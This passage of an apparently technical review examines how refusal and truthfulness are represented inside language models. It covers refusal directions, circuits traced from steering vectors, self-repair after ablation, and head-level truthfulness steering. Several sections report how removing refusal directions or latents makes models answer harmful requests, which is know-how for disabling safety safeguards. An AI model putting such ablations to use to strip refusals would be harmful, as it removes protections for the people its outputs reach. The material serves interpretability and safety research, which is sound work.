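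Wang and colleagues reached a different result when they instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Removing five dimensions had little effect on refusal in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. However, because the models were told to refuse, this test may measure instruction-following as much as refusal. The researchers also intervened only in the middle third of the layers, and later layers could have restored the removed dimensions.

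The strongest evidence against a single direction for harmful requests comes from larger models that reason before they answer. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) trained a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and found the directions the classifier was most sensitive to. The table shows how often Qwen3 models gave harmful answers as Winninger removed more of these directions.

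| Model | None removed | One removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the two largest models, so general damage doesn't explain the increases in those models. But the increases don't establish that refusal has three or five dimensions. Removing the later directions had much less effect when Winninger left the first one in place. Adding the second direction to Qwen3 8B induced some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, and adding the third, fourth or fifth induced almost none. So these directions don't form a concept cone, which requires every direction to induce refusal as well as remove it.

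The single directions may also have been poor ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues had raised the average compliance score of the same 8B model above 0.50 by removing one direction. They used different requests and scoring, but the gap between their result and Winninger's 20% suggests the choice of direction matters a great deal. The extraction method also matters when several directions are used. Five directions found by cone optimization raised the share of harmful answers from Qwen3 8B to only 34%, compared with 73% for Winninger's five.

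Estimates of the number of directions vary with the method. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found that several related directions generally removed refusal better than one. Bunin and colleagues rotated activations within a learned subspace of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Rotating within two dimensions had almost no effect, and the effect leveled off at 20 to 35 dimensions. A rotation can't change an activation's length, so it may need more dimensions than addition or ablation for the same effect.

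Ifebi and colleagues measured how well the directions in multilingual refusal cones separated harmful from harmless requests. The separation fell steeply after the first basis vector. By the third dimension, the weakest directions barely separated the two groups in any of the three models. This suggests fewer than five dimensions, but separation does not show how well a direction controls refusal.

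### How training affects the number

The number of dimensions may depend on the wording of the refusals that a model learns from. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. For each harmful request, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the request's own activation. To estimate how many directions these differences occupy, Labunets used the stable rank:

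stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Each σᵢ² is the total squared length of the differences along one of a set of orthogonal directions, with σ₁² the largest. The stable rank is 1 if all the differences lie along one line and 3 if they are spread equally over three orthogonal directions. In OLMo-2, it was between about 1 and 3.

Labunets attributes this low number partly to repetitive training examples. When many refusals begin with the same word, each example pushes the activations toward that word, so the changes concentrate in similar directions. To test this, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. More variety raised the stable rank, and removing a single direction then stopped fewer refusals. Labunets compared the copies at similar refusal rates, so the difference wasn't simply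 due to some copies refusing more often.

This is evidence that training can change how well a single direction controls refusal, although it comes from one small model and an artificial task. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found the opposite change in Llama 2 7B. The researchers trained the model to keep refusing while they disturbed its activations. Afterward, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with roughly half in the versions without this training.

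The kind of refusal also affects these measurements. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more directions to describe 80% of the variation in activations for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. But the directions that describe this variation don't necessarily control refusal. In the example where the model adds x₁ and x₂, the activations could vary along a hundred other directions without changing the decision to refuse.

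## The components through which refusal steering acts

Counting the directions that control refusal doesn't show how many attention heads and MLPs take part in it. In the network with fifty detectors, a single direction controlled refusal, but no small group of components produced it. To learn whether a few components produce a behavior, researchers have to trace signals between components. Some who did this for steering vectors found that refusal steering works through a fairly small part of a model.

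### Following a steering vector through the model

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They added a difference-in-means vector at one layer to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones.

The experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The two runs usually have different prompts, but here they had the same prompt and only one was steered, so every difference between them came from the steering vector.

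The researchers patched connections, each of which links the output of one component to the input of a later one. Qwen3 8B has 195,865 connections from the steering layer onward, too many to test one by one, so the researchers estimated each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how much a small change in an activation would change the output. The highest-ranked connections formed a candidate circuit.

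To score a circuit, they looked at the points in a reply where the steered and unsteered models would choose different next tokens. The steering effect m is the model's score for the steered choice minus its score for the unsteered one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the effect with full steering, and m(∅) is the effect with none. m(C) is the effect when the circuit's connections carry steered activations and all the others keep their unsteered values. If m(∅) = −4, m(M) = 6 and m(C) = 4.5, the faithfulness is (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.85.

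Reaching a faithfulness of 0.85 required about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large scored below 0.10.

This is good evidence of component localization, but only for the change that steering makes. The other 90% or so of the connections still carry their usual activity, and the model may need them to understand the request and write a coherent reply.

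Cheng and colleagues also steered only the connections outside the circuit. Faithfulness was close to zero, which they took as evidence that the circuit is complete. For the full-sized circuits, this test is weaker than it looks, because steered activity outside them has almost no way to reach the output. The paper's counts imply that Gemma's circuit contains about 92 of the 100 connections into the model's last step, and Qwen's about 499 of 529. Faithfulness was also near zero for smaller circuits, which is better evidence because they leave more of these connections open.

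### Different vectors, one circuit

In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors found by training. One made example replies more likely, and the other made the model prefer one reply to another. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits they acted through overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others.

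The angle between two refusal vectors is therefore poor evidence that they use separate mechanisms, and the same is true of the directions in a refusal cone. The vectors weren't fully independent, though. Cheng and colleagues trained the two learned vectors on answers to harmful requests, and they had produced those answers by steering with the difference-in-means vector. This may have pushed the learned vectors toward the same circuit.

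All three vectors were also added at the same layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning and found that vectors at different layers relied on different mechanisms. A refusal vector added at another layer might likewise act through a different circuit. Other behaviors, such as character traits, might also depend on different attention heads.

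### Where attention heads look and what they pass on

An attention head computes how much weight to give each token and what information to pass on from it. Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights and the passed-on information in turn by replacing their steered values with unsteered ones at every layer. They also tested the steering vector's direct effects by subtracting it from the information the heads pass on or from the MLPs' inputs, without undoing the changes it had already caused elsewhere.

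| What the researchers removed | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads look | 8.83% |
| All changes in what heads pass on | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads pass on | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17% |

A short calculation helps explain why it matters so little where the heads look. Suppose a head gives the tokens weights a₁, a₂, and so on, which add up to 1, and a matrix W turns each activation into what the head passes on. Leaving aside the normalization before the head, adding s to every token gives

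a₁W(x₁ + s) + a₂W(x₂ + s) + … = (a₁Wx₁ + a₂Wx₂ + …) + Ws

The head adds Ws whichever tokens it attends to, because steering adds s at every token. The small loss may therefore be partly a result of steering this way. When a model refuses without steering, the signs of harm come from particular words, so which tokens the heads attend to could matter much more.

The researchers also looked at which vocabulary words Ws makes more likely. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, Ws favored words related to prohibition for all three steering vectors, even though one of those vectors by itself favored only unrelated words. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers picked these words from longer lists that also contained many irrelevant ones.

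Steering also acts through MLPs. At least half of the most important connections in each model lead into an MLP. Steering made Llama give harmful answers to 85% of harmful requests, but to only 9% when the researchers removed the vector's direct effect on MLPs. They say they didn't study the MLPs closely.

### How many coordinates a vector needs

Cheng and colleagues then took each vector and zeroed the coordinates that contributed least to steering. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their coordinates zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

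In Llama, 9 of the 3,072 coordinates in a difference-in-means vector were enough to suppress refusal but not to induce it. When researchers subtracted the vector with only those nine coordinates left, the model gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests in one test, compared with 87% for the full vector. When they added the shortened vector, the model still answered 95.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the full vector.

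Deleting about 40% of the coordinates at random also did little harm. The researchers suggest that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many coordinates. The full vector may instead be stronger than necessary. Deleting a random 40% of coordinates leaves, on average, 60% of the vector's push along its original direction. Scaling the whole vector down to 60% would help distinguish the two explanations.

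Siu and colleagues kept only the largest 51% to 54% of the refusal direction's coordinates, which account for about 95% of its squared length. Ablating this part of the direction from the outputs of selected components had 86% to 99% of the effect of ablating the full direction from those outputs. They concluded that refusal is concentrated in certain coordinates.

A random direction would be about as concentrated. If a vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, the largest 55% by magnitude account for 95% of its squared length. As a control, Siu and colleagues rotated the refusal direction at random, and it stopped working. But this rotation produces a random direction, which we would expect to fail even with all its coordinates. The much deeper cuts by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence of concentration.

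### The components that write the direction

The circuits above begin at the steering layer, so they exclude earlier computations. Siu and colleagues studied those computations by removing the refusal direction from the outputs of selected components. In their four models, they selected 28% to 48% of the upstream components.

To choose the sets, the researchers first removed the direction from a large group of candidate components, then let one component at a time write to it again. No single component brought back more than a few refusals. As the researchers excluded more components, the remaining ones began to have an effect.

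Many exclusions were nearly tied, and breaking the ties at random led to somewhat different final sets. In each model, 8 to 12 components appeared in every set, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. Refusal therefore seems to have a stable core of components. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral, where the selected sets were incomplete, other components partly duplicate this core.

The selected components supplied only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. Attention made the largest individual contributions. Several attention components wrote toward refusal mainly when the request was harmful, while MLPs tended to do so whether or not it was.

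Restricting the intervention to the selected components also made it more selective in one model, Phi-4-Mini. Removing the direction from every upstream component lowered that model's accuracy by 22 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 28 points on math problems. Removing it only from the selected components, and only along the largest coordinates, lowered accuracy by about 2 points and 1 point, respectively. In the other three models, neither intervention lowered accuracy by more than 3 points.

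### Different weights, the same refusals

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for localization in the model's weights in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They set rows of weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one number in the matrix's output. They used two attribution methods to estimate which rows favored compliance with harmful requests more than with matching harmless ones. Removing those rows should make the model refuse more.

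In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits raised refusals of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. Before the edits, the model had refused no more than 49% in any category. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matching harmless requests. For one of the methods, the researchers also tried removing the same number of random rows from each layer. The model then refused 26% of requests involving crime, compared with 93% when they removed the chosen rows. The effect therefore depended on which rows they removed, not only on the rows' layers.

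Yet the two methods chose largely different rows. Of the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both. That is about ten times the overlap with random rows, but still small. Many different sets of weights can therefore be removed to cause refusal, so finding one such set doesn't show that refusal is located there. Eswar and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any of the rows are necessary.

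The test is also indirect, because it removes weights that favor compliance instead of identifying weights that produce refusals. The edits were not very selective either. They raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on math problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

### Steering circuits and the model's own refusals

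A circuit for the steering effect shows how an injected vector spreads through the model, which may differ from how the model refuses without steering. The experimenter adds the vector at one layer and at every token, and chooses its strength. In an ordinary refusal, the model has to build up the signal from the words of the request.

Steering can produce the right behavior without recreating the model's usual activations. Using a puzzle about a hidden bit, Shih and colleagues tested direct edits to the model's record of the state and a steering vector built from attention head outputs. The direct edits produced the intended next state 80% of the time, and the steering vector 64%. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations that held the record.

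Training a vector to have a large effect may add to this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole activation moves the output by 4 and patching one direction alone moves it by 6, the rest must move it back by 2. Training that rewards a larger effect favors such directions. Some learned directions changed the output even at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

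The two trained refusal vectors could have the same weakness, although Tanyel and Ayvaz did not study refusal. The difference-in-means vector is less likely to have it because subtracting averages doesn't optimize for a large effect.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied refusal and political censorship in unsteered models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. Frank swapped the activations of individual heads between sensitive prompts and matching harmless ones. In each model, one "gate" head seemed to help start the refusal, and later heads strengthened it. Qwen's gate head attended to the sensitive words in politically sensitive prompts but to punctuation in the matching ones, so what a head attends to does seem to matter in this case.

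The gates are in layer 17 of Qwen and layer 13 of Gemma. Cheng and colleagues added their vectors after the gates, at layers 20 and 15, so their circuits can't include either gate. The later heads could belong to both circuits. One head in layer 15 of Gemma contributed less to refusal when Frank disabled the gate, and it was also important for one of the trained steering vectors. But each study highlighted only a few heads, so a single match could be a coincidence.

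Ordinary refusal depends on more than the gate. Phi-4-Mini still refused all 30 test requests with the gate disabled, and it refused 18 with 26 heads disabled across several layers. *When Thinking Backfires (2025)* also identifies heads that support refusal in unsteered runs. The most influential are in the lower layers, so a circuit that starts at a middle layer would exclude them.

An injected signal can also fade as it passes through the model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that detects harm in its middle layers and produces refusals in its late ones. The direction for harm was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely at first, but the effect weakened in later layers and then reversed.

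Some evidence suggests that the steering circuits overlap with the natural ones. Cheng and colleagues found that subtracting the vector stopped models from refusing harmful requests that they refused without steering. The steering circuit must therefore meet the model's own refusal mechanism somewhere, though perhaps only near the output. The experiments by Siu and colleagues test natural refusal more directly because they remove signals that the model's own components wrote.

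To test the connection directly, researchers could take a circuit found through steering and test it without steering. They would need pairs of requests of the same length that differ in only a few words, where the model refuses the harmful one and answers the harmless one. They would run the harmless request but give the circuit's connections the values they have on the harmful one. If m now measures the model's preference for refusing over answering, the score would be

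natural faithfulness = (m(harmless, with C from harmful) − m(harmless)) / (m(harmful) − m(harmless))

Researchers would also run the reverse test, in which they give the model the harmful request, set the circuit's connections to their values from the harmless request, and check whether the model still refuses. For comparison, they would need random circuits with the same number of connections in each layer, and a circuit found from the natural pairs across all layers.

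If the steering circuit scored well and reversing it stopped refusals, steering would probably be acting through the later part of the model's usual route to refusal. A low score would mean that the vector mostly acts through a different route. If the circuit scored well but the model still refused after the reversal, the model would have another route to refusal, or other components would have compensated through self-repair.

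## Backup mechanisms that appear after an ablation

An ablation shows how a model works without one of its parts. Other components may contribute more once that part is gone, and this self-repair makes the part look less important than it was.

In the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 in log-odds. The combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

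An experimenter who removes one group at a time will therefore underestimate both, because the backups make up for the loss of the name movers, and the name movers keep working when the backups are removed. Removing only the name movers would also be a poor way to delete the skill, since most of it survives.

Measuring each component in the intact model can't always reveal a backup. Suppose a model's output is a + (1 − a)b, and a and b are both 1. Removing b or changing it slightly leaves the output at 1, just as if b were irrelevant. But once a is set to 0, the output equals b. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on such measurements of the intact model can tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

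One way to find backup heads is to rank heads by how much more damage their removal does once the name movers are gone. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the heads removed first were other sets of three whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

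### The Hydra effect

The researchers who first traced this circuit had already noticed the backup heads and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

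"The Hydra Effect" tested a language model on 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The paper ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. It then compared two measures of the layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's predicted word, which is the word's raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any changes in later layers.

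The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, although we might expect it to be larger because ablating a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output. In the paper's examples, a single later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, while most others barely changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

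Late MLPs also helped restore the logit. They normally lower the logit of the most likely word, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the restoration came from the MLPs.

A small example shows the difference between these two responses. Suppose the output is x + f, where x comes from the part we ablate and f from a later part. If f always equals −x, the output is 0 whether or not x is ablated. If f is 0 while x is intact and equals x's usual value when x is ablated, the output stays at that value. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case, but only the second model has a backup.

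### Repair that doesn't involve a backup

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect when they ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and on ordinary training text instead of factual statements. They measured it as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models from several families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from word to word that a single explanation seemed unlikely.

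Part of the compensation after an ablation comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it enlarges the rest by 2%. The logit falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. This rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda warn that the figure is imprecise. It is a side effect of the ablation and doesn't show that any other component can perform the head's function.

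Neurons that oppose an upstream head explain some of the rest. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often had large effects of this kind, but they differed from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

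Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it has done so. If that signal is missing, a later head would do the job instead. In support, they note that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of repair contributes. They removed the ten heads that did most to supply the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the right name accounted for 0.32 of this, about a third, by suppressing it less. Larger contributions from the other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51, and normalization for the rest.

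Larger models repaired less of the damage. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model made up for the entire loss, while a 12-billion-parameter one still lost about 0.38 logits. The larger model also had backups, since preventing some of its heads from adjusting raised the loss by about 0.30 logits in a similar test. Ablations may be less misleading in large models, but this evidence comes only from name-completion tests.

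### Refusal features that start out inactive

The best evidence of dormant backups for refusal comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. For each of 861 harmful requests, they searched the sparse autoencoder latents of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for a set whose removal would make the model answer instead of refusing. Across all the requests, they found 110 latents in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them led to harmful answers to about 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active latents led to no harmful answers in Llama and five harmful answers in Gemma.

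In Llama, 77 of these 110 latents were inactive on the requests for which they had seemed critical, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. When these inactive latents were left out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Leaving them out should have made no difference, because setting a latent to zero does nothing if it is already zero.

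Prakash and colleagues concluded that removing the active latents switches on other latents, which restore the refusal unless they are removed too. If so, a list of everything active during an ordinary refusal leaves out parts that can produce the refusal when the usual ones are missing.

The evidence that these latents are backups for recognizing harm is weaker, at least in Llama. About 74% of its dormant latents became active on special tokens after the others were removed, nearly all of them on the token that marks the start of the text. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first token can't contain information about the request that follows, and a latent that becomes active there can't be acting as a second detector of harm. It could instead be a side effect of altering an activation that can affect the processing of every later token.

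In Gemma, the dormant latents became active on a wider range of tokens. Increasing their activation during harmless requests made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher settings, refuse to discuss it. This supports a connection between the latents and harm and refusal, although adding a signal doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

One step in the analysis is also puzzling. The paper describes ablating the inactive latents by themselves and keeping only the requests for which this had an effect. But removing latents that are zero everywhere can't affect an otherwise intact model. Either some latents were active on tokens that the first check missed, or the paper describes this step incorrectly. A useful control would be to add randomly chosen inactive latents to the ablation, to see whether they also make it more effective.

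We also shouldn't treat the number of latents as the number of backup mechanisms. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their latents.

### Compensation as standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate during self-repair were already opposing the ablated part, and that the ablation releases this opposition rather than switching them on. If so, the amount released should be proportional to how much of the signal the experimenter removes.

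To test this, they changed an upstream signal in steps. The dose λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it no longer distinguishes the two possible answers, and −1 when it has the value it would have for the opposite answer. They propose that the contribution E of a later component to the right answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the upstream signal, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to that signal. A negative γ means the component counteracts the signal. The table gives an invented example and one of the neurons the researchers fitted in Gemma 2 9B.

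| Upstream signal | λ | own = 1, γ = −1.5 | Gemma neuron: own = −0.195, γ = −0.653 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.5 | −0.85 |
| Removed | 0 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Reversed | −1 | 2.5 | 0.46 |

In the invented example, the component works against the right answer until the signal is removed, and then supports it. The component follows the same formula throughout, though an experimenter who compared only the first two rows might think that a backup had switched on. The Gemma neuron still works slightly against the right answer when the signal is removed, and supports it only when the signal is reversed.

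Ahmad and colleagues tested the formula on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons that account for much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they would have had for the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 52.7% to 56.6%.

This is a striking degree of localization, since each model has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons. But the researchers overstate the neurons' role when they describe these figures as the neurons' share of the verdict. The swap replaces evidence for the right answer with evidence against it, so swapping neurons that fully determined the verdict would completely reverse the preference and score 200%. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, removing the signal without reversing it would reduce the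 preference by only about 26% to 28%. Even after the full swap, the models favored the right answer on average.

The researchers then measured 81 later directions, most of them the outputs of single neurons, that make words related to truth or falsehood more or less likely. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose. As the signal weakened, the contribution to the right answer rose for 52 of them and fell for the other 16. Components whose weights were better aligned with the upstream neurons' output tended to respond more strongly, which supports the claim that the connection exists before any intervention.

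The 68 directions are those with a slope reliably different from zero, though their responses need not be exactly straight. Each line was fitted to three doses and used to predict the response at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but joining neighboring measurements predicted these points better. The response is therefore smooth and close to straight, but it flattens when the dose goes beyond full reversal, where the formula no longer holds.

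The dose scale also shows that setting a neuron to 0 can be far from neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, this pushes the activation past its natural value for the false one. Such differences in dose may explain some of the variation in self-repair between prompts.

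Ahmad and colleagues also repeated the test on the name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they studied followed the formula, and all seven had a negative γ. By far the strongest response came from a head that suppresses words the model is already about to predict. Five of the others were known backup heads.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The results on refusal and on true-or-false verdicts don't directly contradict each other. Ahmad and colleagues tested their formula on those verdicts and on name completion, and they mention refusal only as a conjecture. They also say that the formula wouldn't describe a component that doesn't respond to the signal in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

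The dormant refusal latents could be components of that kind, but inactivity alone doesn't show that they are. A component with own = 1.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes 0 when the signal is intact, 1.5 when it is removed and 3 when it is reversed, so it follows the formula exactly even though it is inactive in the intact model. Latents also stay at zero until the signal they detect passes a threshold, so a signal that rises steadily can look as if it has suddenly switched on.

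The claim that released opposition explains self-repair in general is more doubtful. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads already supported the right name before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, so "opposition" is a misleading word for their role. Their contribution grew as more name movers were removed, which fits a negative γ, but the formula may describe how their contribution changes without explaining why they can support the right name.

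The distinction matters for deleting a behavior because releasing opposition makes the ablated part look less important but can't keep the behavior going by itself. In the earlier example, a head adds 1 and a neuron subtracts 0.7, and removing the head eliminates both contributions. If a model still refuses after an ablation, another part must be supplying a signal for refusal, whether or not that part was active before.

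To test which account fits refusal, researchers could weaken the refusal signal in small steps and measure the activation along each dormant latent's direction, including values too small to activate the latent. A steady change from the first step would suggest a standing response. If nothing changed until the signal was nearly gone, the latent would look more like a true backup.

### What removing a direction at every layer blocks

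Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer, which prevents one kind of self-repair but not others. Suppose a model refuses when x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, where x₁ is the activation along the refusal direction. An early head adds 3 to x₁ on harmful requests. A later head, which can recognize harmful requests from another part of the activation, adds 3 − x₁, which is normally zero.

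If we remove the refusal direction only at the point right after the early head, x₁ falls to 0, but the later head then adds 3 and the model still refuses. If the later head writes to x₁, ablating the direction at every layer also removes that head's contribution, and the model answers. If it writes to x₂ instead, its contribution survives and the model refuses.

Released opposition can also cause the model to refuse after the ablation. Suppose that another part of the model, instead of the later head, adds 2.5 to x₂, and that a neuron subtracts half of x₁ from x₂. Before the ablation, x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the total is 4. After it, x₁ is 0 and the neuron subtracts nothing, so x₂ is 2.5, which is enough for a refusal. If the neuron had kept subtracting 1.5, x₂ would have stayed at 1 and the model would have answered.

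After an ablation removes the refusal direction, normalization can enlarge the components that remain in other directions, including any that contribute to refusal. It can't restore the refusal direction, because that component is 0 and rescaling leaves it at 0.

Ablating a direction at every layer can also hide redundancy among the components that write to it, because the result would be the same whether one head or two could each supply the whole signal. Removing the direction only from selected components, as Siu and colleagues did, can detect this redundancy.

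If a backup uses another direction, the model will still refuse some requests after the refusal direction is ablated. Llama 2's refusals under its default system prompt may be an example, although they could also come from a route that was already active before the ablation. Such backups might use the independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Researchers could search for them with the method that Gong and colleagues used on attention heads. They would ablate the refusal direction at every layer and look for components whose removal now prevents many more refusals than it did in the intact model.

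## Truthfulness directions and how far they generalize

Truthfulness is harder to recognize and count than refusal, because refusals resemble one another and true statements may share only their truth. The term "truthfulness" can also refer to several properties of a model. A model may represent whether a statement is true, meaning that its activations differ reliably between true and false statements. Its outputs may match what it represents as true, which is closer to honesty. Or it may score well on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

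A model can have some of these properties without the others. A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it while accurately reporting what it represents. A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" gives no false answers, so researchers often count only answers that are both true and informative.

### Shifting the outputs of chosen heads

The best-known method for steering toward truthful answers comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. It has four steps:

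1. Run the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell the true answers from the false ones.
3. Keep the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate on answers held out from training.
4. While the model writes, shift the output h of each chosen head:

h′ = h + ασθ

Here θ is the head's difference-in-means direction (true answers minus false ones), scaled to length 1. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength.

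The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate, about 40 percentage points more than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model represents more truth than it expresses. But part of the gap may arise because a probe only has to recognize a true answer, while the model has to produce one.

Steering raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The researchers also found a second direction, at a right angle to the first, that helped separate true from false answers.

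The method's success doesn't show that truthfulness is located in the 48 heads, since Wang and Veitch's optimized edits to Alpaca often worked just as well at randomly chosen heads.

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) later trained a small network on each head to convert its output into a sequence of discrete codes. To choose heads, they ranked them by how well these codes separated truthful from untruthful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top 48 heads barely overlapped with those chosen by linear probes.

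Without steering, that model preferred the true answer on 40.2% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Steering at the probe-selected heads lowered this to 24.5%, and steering at the new ones raised it to 44.4%. The paper's largest reported improvement, 81.5%, is the relative gain from 24.5% to 44.4%. The gain over the unsteered model is 4.2 percentage points.

In Llama-2 7B Chat, steering at the five highest-ranked heads raised the score from 28.5% to 37.0%, and steering at 30 heads raised it to 40.7%. These gains may not show component localization, because the choice of heads mattered less when the vectors were better. With difference-in-means vectors, switching from probe-selected heads to heads from the new ranking raised the score by 4.2 points. With vectors trained to favor truthful answers, switching from that method's own heads to the new ones raised it by only 1.3 points, from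 59.6% to 60.9%. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's result, although neither set of heads in this comparison was random.

### Making a model judge false statements true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements rather than trick questions. They asked Llama 2 models to label statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE.

To find where the models represent truth, the researchers replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" in a false statement, which made it true. They then copied activations from the true version into the false one, one token and layer at a time. The model's verdict changed when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its final punctuation, or at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. They inferred that the activations at the end of the statement represent whether it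 is true. The experiment shows which tokens and layers hold this information, but not which attention heads or MLPs produce it.

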